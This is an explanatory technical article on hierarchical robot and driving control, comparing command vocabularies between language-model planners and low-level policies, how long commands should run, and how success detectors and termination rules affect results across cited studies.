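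Meta-actions were also faster on the 2-billion-parameter model, the one whose latency the researchers measured. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so longer texts delay the trajectory. For example, Peng and colleagues' model wrote about 10 tokens for a trajectory alone, 85 with meta-actions, and 144 with meta-actions and reasoning.

In their study, however, adding reasoning to the meta-actions reduced the error by a further 5%. They also trained a model to criticize and revise its own meta-actions. When this step was optional, the model used it in 15% of scenes and had an error of 0.77. When the researchers required it in every scene, the error rose to 0.93. Written reasoning may therefore be worth adding in difficult scenes even if meta-actions are enough for ordinary ones.

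### Weighing information against predictability

A finer vocabulary gives the lower layer more information but makes the planner's own choice harder. Zheng and colleagues' results allow a rough measurement of both effects. The error in the oracle setting shows how much the command leaves open, and the additional error in the predicted setting shows what the planner's mistakes cost:

$$\text{error with predicted commands} = \text{error with correct commands} + \text{cost of wrong commands}$$

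For the largest model, the error is 2.29 + 1.21 = 3.50 metres with structured text and 2.38 + 1.11 = 3.49 metres with meta-actions. The text's extra information reduces the error by 9 centimetres, but its mistakes add 10 centimetres more than those in the meta-actions. For the smallest model, the sums are 2.48 + 1.40 = 3.88 and 2.47 + 1.15 = 3.62, so the text's extra information doesn't reduce the error, and its mistakes add 25 centimetres more. The best level of detail therefore depends on the model, and probably also on the amount of training data.

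A designer can run the same test on any proposed vocabulary. If the error is high even with correct commands, the commands are too coarse or the lower layer is too weak to carry them out. If the error is low with correct commands but high with predicted ones, the planner needs a coarser vocabulary or better training. A designer should repeat the test after reinforcement learning, since Zheng and colleagues compared levels of detail only in models that had learned by imitation.

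The test also measures error as distance from one human's trajectory, which penalizes a planner for waiting where the human went, even if both choices were safe. Guan and colleagues warn that this kind of measurement can mislead, and suggest also counting collisions and other infractions while the planner drives.

Splitting a command into parts can make a large vocabulary easier to learn. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines a set of paths with a separate set of speed profiles. With 100 of each, a planner can express 10,000 trajectories by learning only 200 items. Every recording of a path also helps it learn that path at all speeds. DriveMA's separate labels for speed and direction use the same idea. But the parts aren't fully independent, so the planner still has to rule out combinations such as a sharp bend at motorway speed.

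## Choosing the wording of commands from a language model to a robot

DriveMA's planner uses only four speed labels and ten direction labels. A kitchen robot deals with far more objects and ways of handling them, so designers often let the planner write free text. The planner is then usually a VLM, and the low-level controller, which roboticists call a *policy*, is usually a VLA. Free-text commands can vary in how detailed they are. To get a carrot into a pot, a VLM could name the whole task, name the next step, or tell the gripper to move left.

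The policy limits the choice of wording, because it may not respond to commands more detailed than those it was trained on. Most robot datasets describe each recording with one short sentence about the whole task. *Steerability* is how reliably a policy changes its behaviour when its command changes. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, argue that poor steerability is a major bottleneck. A VLM may work out exactly where to grasp an object, but this doesn't help if the policy can't follow a command that specifies the place.

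### Six levels of command

Chen and colleagues distinguish six styles of command. Numbers in square brackets are pixel positions in the camera image.

| Style | Example | What the planner must work out | What the policy's training data must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | "Put the carrot in the pot" | The goal | Recordings with a sentence for each task |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" | The order of the steps and which ones are finished | Recordings divided into steps, with a description of each |
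| Single motion | "Move left" | Where the gripper is relative to its target, checked every few moments | Short pieces of motion with their directions |
| Path in the image | "Move from [130, 75] to [104, 36]" | The route of the gripper across the image | The gripper's pixel position throughout each recording |
| Point in the image | "Grasp the object at [126, 64]" | Which pixels show the right object | The pixel positions of objects |
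| Combination | "Move left to the carrot at [136, 87]" | Everything its parts require | Examples that mix the styles |

The commands in the first three rows go from coarse to fine. A planner that issues whole tasks can let the policy run until the carrot is in the pot. One that issues single motions has to process new images constantly and detect when the gripper has moved far enough.

The image-based styles don't fit on this scale. A point identifies the object precisely but doesn't specify the motion. A path specifies the motion across the image but not the depth, and it doesn't have to identify an object. A designer therefore chooses which details to specify as well as how many.

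### Designs built on motions, subtasks and paths

In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) use phrases describing single motions as a step between the task and the robot's actions. A vision-language model with 55 billion parameters receives an image and a task such as "close the pistachio jar", and writes a phrase such as "rotate arm right". The same model then receives the phrase along with the image and task, and outputs the movement. Software wrote the training phrases by measuring how the hand, gripper and base were moving, ignoring small movements and naming the rest in order of size. This produced over 2,500 phrases.

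On eight difficult kitchen tasks, RT-H succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 25% for RT-2, a model that goes straight from the task to the movement. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced every movement phrase with an arbitrary number, so the words themselves helped. Phrases for similar movements, such as "move arm up" and "move arm up and right", share words, and numbering them removes that overlap.

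Belkhale and colleagues describe the same trade-off between detail and predictability that arises in driving, and in their case predicting the phrases helped. On one set of kitchen recordings, the squared error of the predicted movement was 30.2 for RT-2, 24.9 for RT-H using the phrases it predicted, and 17.9 for RT-H given the correct phrases.

Describing motions in readable phrases also makes it easy for a person to correct the robot. If the gripper closes too early, an operator can type "move arm forward", and the policy turns the phrase into a movement that suits the scene. The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each task and retrained the model to predict the corrected phrases, which raised its success rate from 40% to 63%. RT-2's success rate fell from 25% to 13% after training on the same number of episodes in which operators had corrected the robot by remote control.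 The researchers suspect that 30 episodes were too few for that method and that the operators' movements differed too much from the original data.

Phrases also introduced a new kind of failure. The robot sometimes got stuck after grasping an object because the model kept predicting "close gripper", but the engineers could tell what was wrong from the phrase.

In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) chose subtasks such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which took one to three seconds in the training recordings. Their planner, a small vision-language model (VLM), receives the camera images and a request such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" It issues a new subtask every second, or immediately if the user interrupts. To train it, the researchers showed a larger VLM many recorded subtasks and had it generate requests that could have led to them.

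The trained planner was over 40% more accurate than GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, at choosing commands that matched the user's request. GPT-4o had received a list of common subtasks but no robot training, and it sometimes issued commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert issued the subtasks instead, the same policy carried them out almost without error, so most of the failures came from the planner. One cause may be that the planner had no information about what the policy could do, apart from its training examples.

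When commands are paths drawn on the camera image, the planner can learn from data that doesn't come from the robot it will control. In *HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the planner is a VLM that draws a rough line for the gripper to follow and marks where it should open and close. The researchers trained it on 770,000 examples of locating objects, 320,000 paths from simulation and 110,000 paths from other robots' recordings, plus general questions about images. None of the data came from the test environment. The policy learned from 320 demonstrations on the real robot, with the correct path drawn over each camera image. However, this training doesn't force the policy to follow the line.

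Across 222 trials, HAMSTER beat OpenVLA, a widely used single-level VLA. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's summary gives an average of 20 percentage points, or 50%, while its discussion of the results describes a more than twofold improvement. In ten trials with a new camera position, the policy's average score was 0.73 when the path was drawn over the image and 0.98 when it was in a separate image. Adding the simulated data to OpenVLA's training did not improve its score on basic tasks (0.54, compared with 0.58 without that data), which supports the idea that a single-level model can't use such data as easily as a layered one.

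Li and colleagues acknowledge that a flat path can't convey force or rotation. It would be a poor command for tightening a screw cap, for example.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of command in one prompt. The prompt can include the task, the current subtask, pictures of the desired near future, and labels for speed and quality. During training, the researchers left out parts of the prompt at random, so the policy can also work with an incomplete one. The pictures supply details that are hard to put into words. For example, a picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to grasp it, which the command "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A separate image-generating model produces these pictures from the camera view and the subtask.

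The quality labels allow the policy to learn from clumsy and failed attempts without imitating them at run time. Training data has a quality score from 1 to 5, and a user who wants good work puts a 5 in the prompt. The policy folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry folding. It did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. A person can also coach the policy through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one subtask at a time. A planner trained on these instructions can then guide the robot without the person.

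### From 38,000 labels to nearly 2 million commands

Chen and colleagues tried to make a policy follow all six styles without collecting any new robot data. They started with Bridge, a dataset of recordings of a small WidowX arm, which has about 38,000 task labels. Their labelling process has several steps:

- A program derives the motions, such as "move left", from the recorded movement of the arm.
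- Molmo, a VLM, lists up to four objects in the scene and locates each one in the first image. SAM 2, a model that tracks objects in video, follows them through the rest of the recording.
- A small detector, trained on 100 images that people had marked by hand, finds the gripper in every image.
- Google's Gemini 2.0 receives the task, motions and object names, and divides the recording into subtasks. This gave 206,000 subtasks, or about five for every original label.
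- Gemini then receives the pixel positions as well and rewrites each subtask in the different styles. This gave nearly 2 million commands, almost ten for every subtask.

During training, each image comes with one command, picked at random from all that apply to it. The same movement toward a carrot may appear with the command "reach for the carrot", with "move left and down", or with a pixel position. The policy therefore learns to make the same movement in response to several kinds of command.

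The method doesn't teach the policy any new movements. Chen and colleagues warn that it needs varied recordings and wouldn't easily work with LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark where all demonstrations of a task look much the same. Later fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a policy less steerable. The automatic labels may also contain mistakes. According to the instructions given to Gemini, the object detector sometimes picks the wrong one of several similar objects, so a designer who copies this process should check a sample of the labels by hand.

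### How the planner picks a style

The researchers built two planners. One is a 7-billion-parameter VLM that they fine-tuned on the new commands. It writes a short explanation of what the robot should do next and then a command, which the policy follows for five steps. Its training examples used a random style for each situation, so it didn't learn which style works best.

The other planner is Gemini 3.0 without any robot training, and it chooses the style deliberately. Its prompt describes the strengths and weaknesses of each style:

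- Subtasks are reliable for familiar objects, but the policy may not recognize an unfamiliar name or may confuse similar objects.
- Single motions are good for small corrections, left-and-right tasks and unusual heights, but they may send the gripper to the wrong object.
- Points help with objects that the policy doesn't recognize by name, but they are less reliable in clutter or when something hides the object.
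- Combinations can make up for these weaknesses, but a very specific command may be unlike anything in the training data.

Gemini also receives the earlier images and commands. It describes the scene, decides what should happen next, writes a candidate command at every level and picks one. The policy follows that command for 20 steps. If the same type of command has failed to make progress more than once, Gemini has to switch to a different level. When the command uses a point, Gemini only has to describe the object, and a second call to Gemini finds the pixel. The researchers left out paths because Gemini was bad at drawing them.

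In one trial, the robot went to the wrong banana after a command that used a point, so Gemini switched to commanding a motion towards the right side of the table. In another, the robot failed to lift a mushroom with both a subtask command and a motion command, so Gemini switched to a point to get a more precise grasp.

### Results with human and automatic planners

The first experiment used a person as the planner, to find out how much the policy could do with good commands. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't steer the arm directly. When they could use any style of command, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts.

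The person also tried each style alone. Every style did better than giving the policy the whole task, but none was best throughout:

| Style used alone | Result with a human planner |
|---|---|
| Subtasks | Never the best, but reliable with familiar objects |
| Single motions | Best for tasks about left and right, and best single style overall |
| Paths and points | Best for objects whose names were not in the training data |

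Although "move left" is vague, it was the best single style because the policy also takes the situation into account. In the recordings, an arm that moves left with an empty gripper is usually on its way to pick something up, so the policy moves left *and down* towards an object. If the gripper is already holding something, the policy may move left and up towards a container instead.

The second experiment used the fine-tuned planner on 12 groups of tasks. The average success rates were:

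| System | Success |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, whole task only | 50.5% |
| π0.5, whole task only | 61.3% |
| Embodied Chain-of-Thought, a single-level model that writes its reasoning before it acts | 77.5% |
| Steerable OpenVLA, planner without written reasoning | 66.7% |
| Steerable OpenVLA, planner with written reasoning | 84.6% |
| Steerable π0.5, planner with written reasoning | 83.7% |

The lead over plain OpenVLA is large, but the seven-point lead over Embodied Chain-of-Thought could be partly chance, because each average has a standard error of three to four points. Most of the benefit came in unfamiliar situations. When the target was unusually high up, success rose from 8% with plain OpenVLA to 83%. On the familiar task of putting vegetables into a pot or bowl, it rose only from 72% to 89%. Plain π0.5 did better than its steerable version at placing a spoon or carrot on a plate or towel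 (100% compared with 83%).

The third experiment gives the clearest measure of what a wider vocabulary adds. The researchers compared Gemini with access to several styles against the same model restricted to subtasks. The restricted version resembles SayCan, an earlier system in which a language model picks the robot's next skill. The tasks had several steps, and the scores show the average percentage of steps completed:

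| Task | OpenVLA, no planner | Subtasks only | Several styles, no reasoning | Several styles, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 48 | 64 | 78 | 84 |
| Hammer onto the towel | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Screw onto the plate | 60 | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Pots stacked on the towel | 40 | 60 | 90 | 65 |

Among planners that wrote out their reasoning, the one restricted to subtasks scored 64 and the one with several command styles scored 84, a gain of 20 points from access to more styles. Without written reasoning, the planner with several styles scored 78. That six-point difference could be due to chance, and the version without reasoning did better on the pot-stacking task. On the screw task, a planner restricted to subtasks did worse than no planner.

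### When the policy grasps the wrong object

One attempt at the screw task shows how this can happen. A screw, a plate, a mushroom and a corn cob lay on the table, and the robot had to put the screw on the plate. The planner correctly located the screw on the left and issued "grasp the screw", but the policy picked up the corn. The planner detected the mistake, issued "release the corn" and repeated "grasp the screw". The policy picked up the corn again, and on the next two tries it picked up the mushroom.

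Every command in this log is sensible, and the planner describes the scene accurately. The policy went wrong because the word "screw" doesn't appear in its robot training data. The training data of the VLM it was built from probably contained the word many times, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that training on images and captions doesn't determine how accurately a policy will locate the object a command names. The planner could only issue subtasks, so it had no other way to identify the screw and could only undo the mistake and try again.

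Chen and colleagues think that "move up and left" would probably have worked, although they didn't test it in this attempt. The policy was trained on a huge number of recordings that use those words with all kinds of objects. It may also be able to grasp a screw, even though it can't connect the word "screw" to the object, because a screw is similar in shape to things it has handled. Once the gripper is moving in the right direction, it should reach the screw, because the policy tends to move toward things it can pick up.

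The same habit would cause a mistake if the mushroom were also up and to the left. In that case, "grasp the object at" followed by the screw's pixel position would be a better choice. Points chosen by a person did well with unfamiliar objects, but points can also fail, as with the banana. Having several styles helps because they tend to fail for different reasons, so a planner that detects a failure can try another style.

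However, the planner doesn't always find the right alternative. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the planner's limited understanding of what the policy can do. For example, the planner may issue the correct next subtask just after the robot puts an object down, but the policy picks the same object up again. A command to move away first would avoid this, but the planner rarely finds it.

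### The case for a single vocabulary

A planner with only one style of command can't choose the wrong style, and the system needs fewer test attempts. If a designer wants 20 attempts with each of 30 objects in each style, one style requires 600 attempts and six require 3,600, not counting switches between styles. By comparison, Chen and colleagues ran a little over 650 attempts across all three experiments.

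Auditing is also easier, particularly if the commands are numbers. Software can measure how far the gripper ended up from a commanded position, but if a policy receives "move left" and picks up a carrot on the left, it's hard to tell whether the policy followed the command.

*H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single command of this kind. Its planner predicts the gripper's position and orientation at the next important moment, and whether it should be open or closed. Labelling is simple, because an important moment is any point where the gripper has just opened or closed, or the end of the recording. On a real two-armed robot, H-VLA beat the strongest competing system by 10 percentage points in familiar conditions, 47 with objects in new positions and 16 with new scenes or objects. The researchers also expressed all motion relative to the camera and changed the training schedule,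 so the type of command is probably not the only reason for the gains.

Numeric commands can even replace most of the policy. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM writes each movement as a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation in degrees and a gripper opening. Conventional software then computes the joint angles. The format is so strict that a program can block any character that would break it, which prevents malformed commands but not wrong numbers.

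At this level, the planner needs information that a policy would otherwise learn from robot data. The researchers draw the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's image, supply the distance to the nearest surface ahead and explain what each number means. A 27-billion-parameter VLM with no robot training picked up a cucumber in 93% of attempts and closed a laptop every time, but folded a towel in only 33% of attempts. It generally failed at harder tasks, such as opening the laptop or hanging a cup on a peg.

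The 20-point gain from using several styles shows that subtasks alone were a poor choice for tasks with unfamiliar objects and unusual motions. It doesn't rule out using a single style. An automatic planner that used only motions or only points might have come closer to the full system, but the researchers didn't test one. In a factory where the robot handles the same 20 parts every day, the policy can learn all their names, and subtasks may be enough.

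### Deciding which levels to support

A designer can start with the coarsest commands and add finer ones only where tests show a need:

1. Write down the objects, places and movements that the tasks involve, and check which of them appear in the policy's training labels. Missing names are an early warning of failures like the one with the screw. The language matters too. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, report that developers train and test current VLAs only in English, so commands in another language need their own tests.
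2. Have a person issue subtasks to the policy, with a delay between commands that matches the planner's. If nearly everything works, as it did in Hi Robot, the policy doesn't need more styles, and any remaining failures call for a better planner.
3. Sort the failures by what went wrong. If the robot goes to the wrong object, try points. If it goes to the right object from the wrong side or at the wrong height, try motions or paths. If the grip itself is wrong, try a picture of the goal or an exact gripper position. For tasks that depend on force, none of these is likely to be enough, and the designer should consider the impedance commands described earlier.
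4. Check that both layers can handle the new style. The recordings must contain enough variety for the policy to learn it, and the planner must be able to produce it accurately. Gemini's trouble with drawing paths was a good reason to leave them out, even though a person could use them well.
5. Run the complete system with and without the new style on the same tasks, and keep the style only if the improvement is clearly larger than the variation between runs. If the planner has more than one style, give it a rule for switching after repeated failures and a limit on the number of attempts, after which the robot stops and calls for help.

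## Choosing how long one command runs

The designer also has to decide how long a command runs before the planner may replace it, which is called the execution horizon. A longer horizon means fewer decisions, so the system needs less computation and, by the formulas given earlier, less training. It also simplifies *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which decision earned a later reward. A robot that succeeds after a minute has received 120 commands if each lasts half a second, but only seven or eight if each lasts eight seconds. However, a longer horizon also means that the low-level controller spends longer acting on an old observation.

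### What a long command costs a moving car

For a car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), the cost is easy to calculate:

| Duration of command | Distance covered | Decisions per minute | Distance to a stop, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 120 | 26 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 30 | 49 m |
| 8 s | 120 m | 7.5 | 139 m |

In a bad case, a pedestrian steps out just after a command starts and the low-level controller can't detect pedestrians, so the car doesn't brake until the planner issues its next command. Braking alone, from 15 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared, takes 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. If the pedestrian appears at a random moment, the average delay before braking is half the command's duration.

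A designer can also use the calculation to limit how long a command runs. If the planner detects pedestrians from 40 metres away, the car has 21.25 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.4 seconds. The command's duration plus the planner's computing time must not exceed 1.4 seconds. A command that lasts eight seconds, such as "follow the lane", is acceptable only if the low-level controller can brake for obstacles by itself.

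The main reason to make some commands longer is to save computing time. In *From Pixels to Legs* (2020), Jain, Iscen and Caluwaerts measured this saving on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find a goal among pillars. The robot's low level ran 500 times a second. When the high level, which processed the camera images, also ran at every step, the controller needed 30 milliseconds of computing for each 2-millisecond step. Running the high level every 50 steps cut this to 0.7 milliseconds and made training about nine times faster. Commands lasting 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds all worked about equally well, though the pillars never moved.

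### Why the inner loop has to be faster

A low-level controller needs to finish most of a correction before the planner measures the result. Suppose a car is 1 metre too far left, and its planner corrects the error by shifting the target position 1 metre to the right. If the car has moved only 0.2 metres when the planner measures the error again, the planner shifts the target by another 0.8 metres. The target is now 1.8 metres from the starting point, although the car needed to move only 1 metre. If the car keeps covering a fifth of the distance to the target between decisions, it ends up 0.48 metres too far right before it turns back. If it covers 95% each time, it overshoots by less than 5 centimetres.

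A common rule of thumb in control engineering is to make the inner loop five to ten times faster than the loop that commands it. The inner loop's speed depends on how quickly the machine responds, not just on how often the software runs. A PD controller that computes a torque 1,000 times a second may still take a second to reach its target if its gains are low.

The inner loop also has to handle disturbances between commands, such as a foot slipping. Gao and colleagues note that slow planning can coexist with rapid contact correction as long as their outputs remain consistent. For example, a fast controller can stiffen its grip on a slipping cup without conflict unless the planner has just commanded it to let go.

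### Why very short steps are hard to learn from

A planner that learns by trial and error might seem to benefit from acting as often as the hardware allows, since it could still repeat an action whenever that was best. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, showed why this fails for a widely used family of algorithms. *Q-learning* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and picks the action with the highest estimate. For a step of length $\delta t$,

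$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\,V(s'), \qquad s' \approx s + F(s,a)\,\delta t$$

where $r$ is the reward per unit of time, $V$ the value of a state under the policy, and $F$ the rate at which the state changes. The action affects the result only through $r$ and $F$, and $\delta t$ multiplies both. As the step gets shorter, the estimates for all actions therefore approach the same number, $V(s)$.

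Suppose the return from a state is about 20, and a good action is worth 0.5 more than a bad one for every second it lasts. If actions last one second, the difference is 0.5. If they last a hundredth of a second, it is 0.005, and a network whose estimates are off by 0.1 will often choose the wrong action. In the experiments of Tallec and colleagues, two standard algorithms based on such estimates collapsed when the steps were short. They addressed this by learning the difference between actions separately, divided by the step length $\delta t$ so that it doesn't shrink as the steps get shorter.

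If the discount stays fixed, shorter steps also shorten the horizon in seconds. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which lasts 10 seconds at 10 steps per second but only 1 second at 100 steps per second. A designer who makes the steps ten times shorter should raise $\gamma$ to about 0.999 to keep the horizon at 10 seconds.

The simplest way to lengthen the steps is *action repetition*, in which the controller holds each action for $k$ steps. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, split the resulting loss into two parts:

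$$\|Q^* - Q_k^{\pi}\| \;\le\; \|Q^* - Q_k^*\| + \|Q_k^* - Q_k^{\pi}\|$$

$Q^*$ is the value of the best policy that can change its action at every step, $Q_k^*$ is the value of the best policy that holds each action for $k$ steps, and $Q_k^{\pi}$ is the value of the policy actually learned. The first part, $Q^* - Q_k^*$, is the loss from holding actions, which would remain even with perfect learning. It is zero for $k$ = 1, and the bound on it grows with $k$ and with how fast the system changes. The second part, $Q_k^* - Q_k^{\pi}$, is the learning error, and its bound contains the factor $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$. For $\gamma$ = 0.99, this factor falls from 99 at $k$ = 1 to 24 at $k$ = 4 and 12 at $k$ = 8.

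The researchers trained policies from fixed recordings of simulated tasks and measured the average return (higher is better):

| Task | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 2 | $k$ = 4 | $k$ = 8 | $k$ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 169.9 | 176.5 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −116.7 | −113.1 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −377.2 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −165.8 | −12.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −121.2 |
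| Hopping on one leg | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 73.4 |

On the cart, holding each action for four steps gave the best result, but when each was held for eight, the pole fell almost at once. A designer who lengthens commands gradually may therefore get no warning before performance collapses.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that a simulated hopper learned best with no repetition. This result is harder to interpret because training updated the network once per decision, so longer repetition also meant fewer updates. Metelli and colleagues point out that the best duration depends on the learning algorithm as well as the machine.

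A policy can act at a different rate from that of its training data. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) trained two policies for a balancing task on coarsely timed data, and both failed when they acted at that coarse rate. When they acted every 0.02 seconds instead, the policy trained with a continuous-time method balanced for the full ten seconds in every trial, while the one trained with ordinary Q-learning still failed after about 1.3 seconds.

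Imitation learning doesn't have to rank actions by their returns, but short steps can still cause problems. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) compared training on 15 and 60 actions a second. The higher rate helped one kind of policy but made two vision-language-action models jitter.

### Three ways to end a command

Commands in words usually run for seconds, and a robot may need 4 seconds for "pick up the banana" on one attempt and 12 on the next. The planner could run again after a fixed interval, when a detector reports success, or after a duration it predicted when it issued the command. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) compared these three options on a simulated two-armed robot at a table.

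The study had three categories of task. Short ones needed a single step, such as "put the banana in the bowl". Long ones needed several, such as "put all the cubes into the green cup". Reasoning tasks used indirect instructions, such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each category had five tasks with 200 trials per task, and each trial lasted at most two minutes. The standard planner was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the low level was a VLA with 3 billion parameters. The researchers varied one component at a time. The success rates for the three termination conditions, in percent, were:

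| Termination condition | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval of 8 seconds | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |
| Duration predicted by the planner | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |

Predicted durations did worst on long tasks, probably because the VLA's behaviour varies too much between attempts. But planners can learn to set durations. The high level in *From Pixels to Legs*, like Minitaur's planner, learned to issue shorter commands in bends. Unlike Gemini, it trained together with its low level, and it only had to predict when it would next need a camera image, not when a job would be finished.

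The detector's lead over the fixed interval is less certain. Hu and colleagues report 52.4% on long tasks for the standard set-up in most of their comparisons, but 58.2% for what should be the same set-up in their comparison of memory lengths. If the higher figure is right, the detector has no advantage on long tasks. The detector also had unusually good input, because the simulator supplied data on which objects were touching.

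For fixed intervals, the researchers recommend 4 to 8 seconds. Shorter intervals generally worked a little better but required more calls to the planner, and much longer ones made the robot run out of time. Suppose a task has five steps that take 9 seconds each. With a 4-second interval, the planner can move on from each step after 12 seconds, so the task takes 60 seconds. With an 8-second interval it takes 80. With a 30-second interval it takes 150, which is over the two-minute limit even though the robot moves for only 45 seconds. An interval shorter than the step does little harm, because the planner can issue the same command again.

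### When the detector is wrong

Hu and colleagues also corrupted 10, 30 or 50% of the detector's answers. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false reports of success severely hurt performance because the planner moved on to the next step too early. The risk grows with each check. If a detector checks a command four times before the robot finishes and wrongly reports success 30% of the time, the chance that the command runs to its end is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

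Missed successes did only moderate harm, but the researchers made each error independent of the last. With independent errors, even a detector that misses half of all successes has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row. A real detector whose camera can't see into the bowl may miss every success, in which case the command never ends. Every success detector therefore needs a timeout.

Requiring repeated confirmation reduces false alarms. The planner in *GraphPoint* (2026) advances only when estimated progress exceeds 0.9 on two consecutive calls to the policy. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 10% per check would fall to 1% per pair of checks.

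Other systems have the planner reconsider the command regularly. In *HEIR* (2026), the planner chooses between "continue", "switch" and "done" at each decision point, and when it switches, it predicts the observable condition that will mark the new step as complete. In *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the planner restates the current step each time, and the robot carries on if the step hasn't changed. Camera images don't always show whether a step is complete. In the paper's cooking task, the layered system kept a record of completed steps. Policies without one tended to add salt repeatedly or leave it out, because salt hardly changes how a pan of eggs looks.

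The old command may still be running after the planner decides to switch. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a new instruction takes effect only after the current action chunk ends, so a one-second chunk can delay it by up to a second. The system in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) discards the chunk waiting to run as soon as its evaluator judges a step complete.

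### How much the rest of the system matters

Hu and colleagues studied other components besides termination, and they also compared three complete systems. The flat system passed the whole task to the VLA. The naive hierarchy added a planner that received raw images and issued commands at fixed intervals, without written reasoning or memory. The best hierarchy had a success detector and a planner that reasoned in writing before issuing commands, using lessons from earlier episodes and text descriptions of the scene.

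| System | Short | Long | Reasoning | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

In simulation, the best hierarchy's scene descriptions and success detector both used contact data from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. In the separate test of scene descriptions, the standard set-up scored 52.4% on long tasks with contact data, 47.9% with object positions that a VLM had found in the image, and 38.8% with the raw image alone. The real robot, which had to put fruit on plates of matching colour, used only camera images to describe scenes and detect success, and it still did best with the full design. But that test covered just 15 pieces of fruit in five trials, so the difference between 9 and 12 pieces could easily be chance.

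A low-level policy that ignores its commands does more damage than a poor termination rule. In a separate test with different models, the researchers fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on a single instruction. This made the policy less steerable, and the layered system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%, below the 43.3% that a flat system achieved on the same tasks. In the main simulation, fine-tuning a smaller VLA on demonstrations from the same simulator cut success on long tasks from 41.3% to 7.5%, but on short tasks only from 63.4% to 54.6%. A designer who tests a fine-tuned policy only on short tasks could miss most of the harm.

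To test whether the planner's design would still matter with a better low-level controller, Hu and colleagues replaced the VLA with a script. The script carried out commands almost perfectly if they contained certain verbs and nouns, and otherwise did nothing. With the full hierarchy, the robot succeeded in about 95% of attempts at a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the hierarchy lowered the success rate, in the worst case to nearly zero. The planner's design would therefore still matter with a near-perfect low-level controller, but this test probably exaggerates how much, because the script rejects unfamiliar wording that a VLA could often follow.

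### When objects move

The study's scenes were static, and the researchers assumed delays didn't matter. Their recommendation of 4 to 8 seconds per command therefore applies to a robot that tidies a table, but not to a car or a robot that catches a ball.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested π0.5 on moving objects, including cubes on a conveyor belt. They worked one layer further down and varied the execution horizon, which is how much of each action chunk the robot carries out before the VLA processes a new image. The best horizon was 5 steps, or a quarter of a second, for a version of the policy from early in training, and 15 steps for a later version. The later version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so with a shorter horizon it received almost the same image each time, kept predicting the same slow start and never got past it.

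Waiting for computation did more harm. With a horizon of 10 steps, policies that stopped to compute each new chunk succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed the next chunk during the current motion succeeded in 60 to 75%. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials on the real robot, but the gap is large.

*PACE* (2026) reports gains from an adaptive horizon, which varies how many steps of each chunk are run. Within a single shoe-placing attempt, it ran between 14 and 37 steps per chunk, with more during steady motion and fewer near slow transitions. But when Li and colleagues tried ending a chunk early whenever the policy was uncertain, this never beat the best fixed horizon. They point out that a policy can be confident when the object is about to move away, and uncertain when a new image wouldn't help.

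A third option is to issue long commands but let a fast monitor interrupt them. In *RoboMATCH*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated robot directly. Calls to the model took up more than 90% of the task time, so frequent calls made the task slow. With each long command, the model also wrote conditions for a small local program to check at every step, such as that an object had not shifted in the gripper. If a condition failed or a measurement was missing, the robot stopped and called the model.

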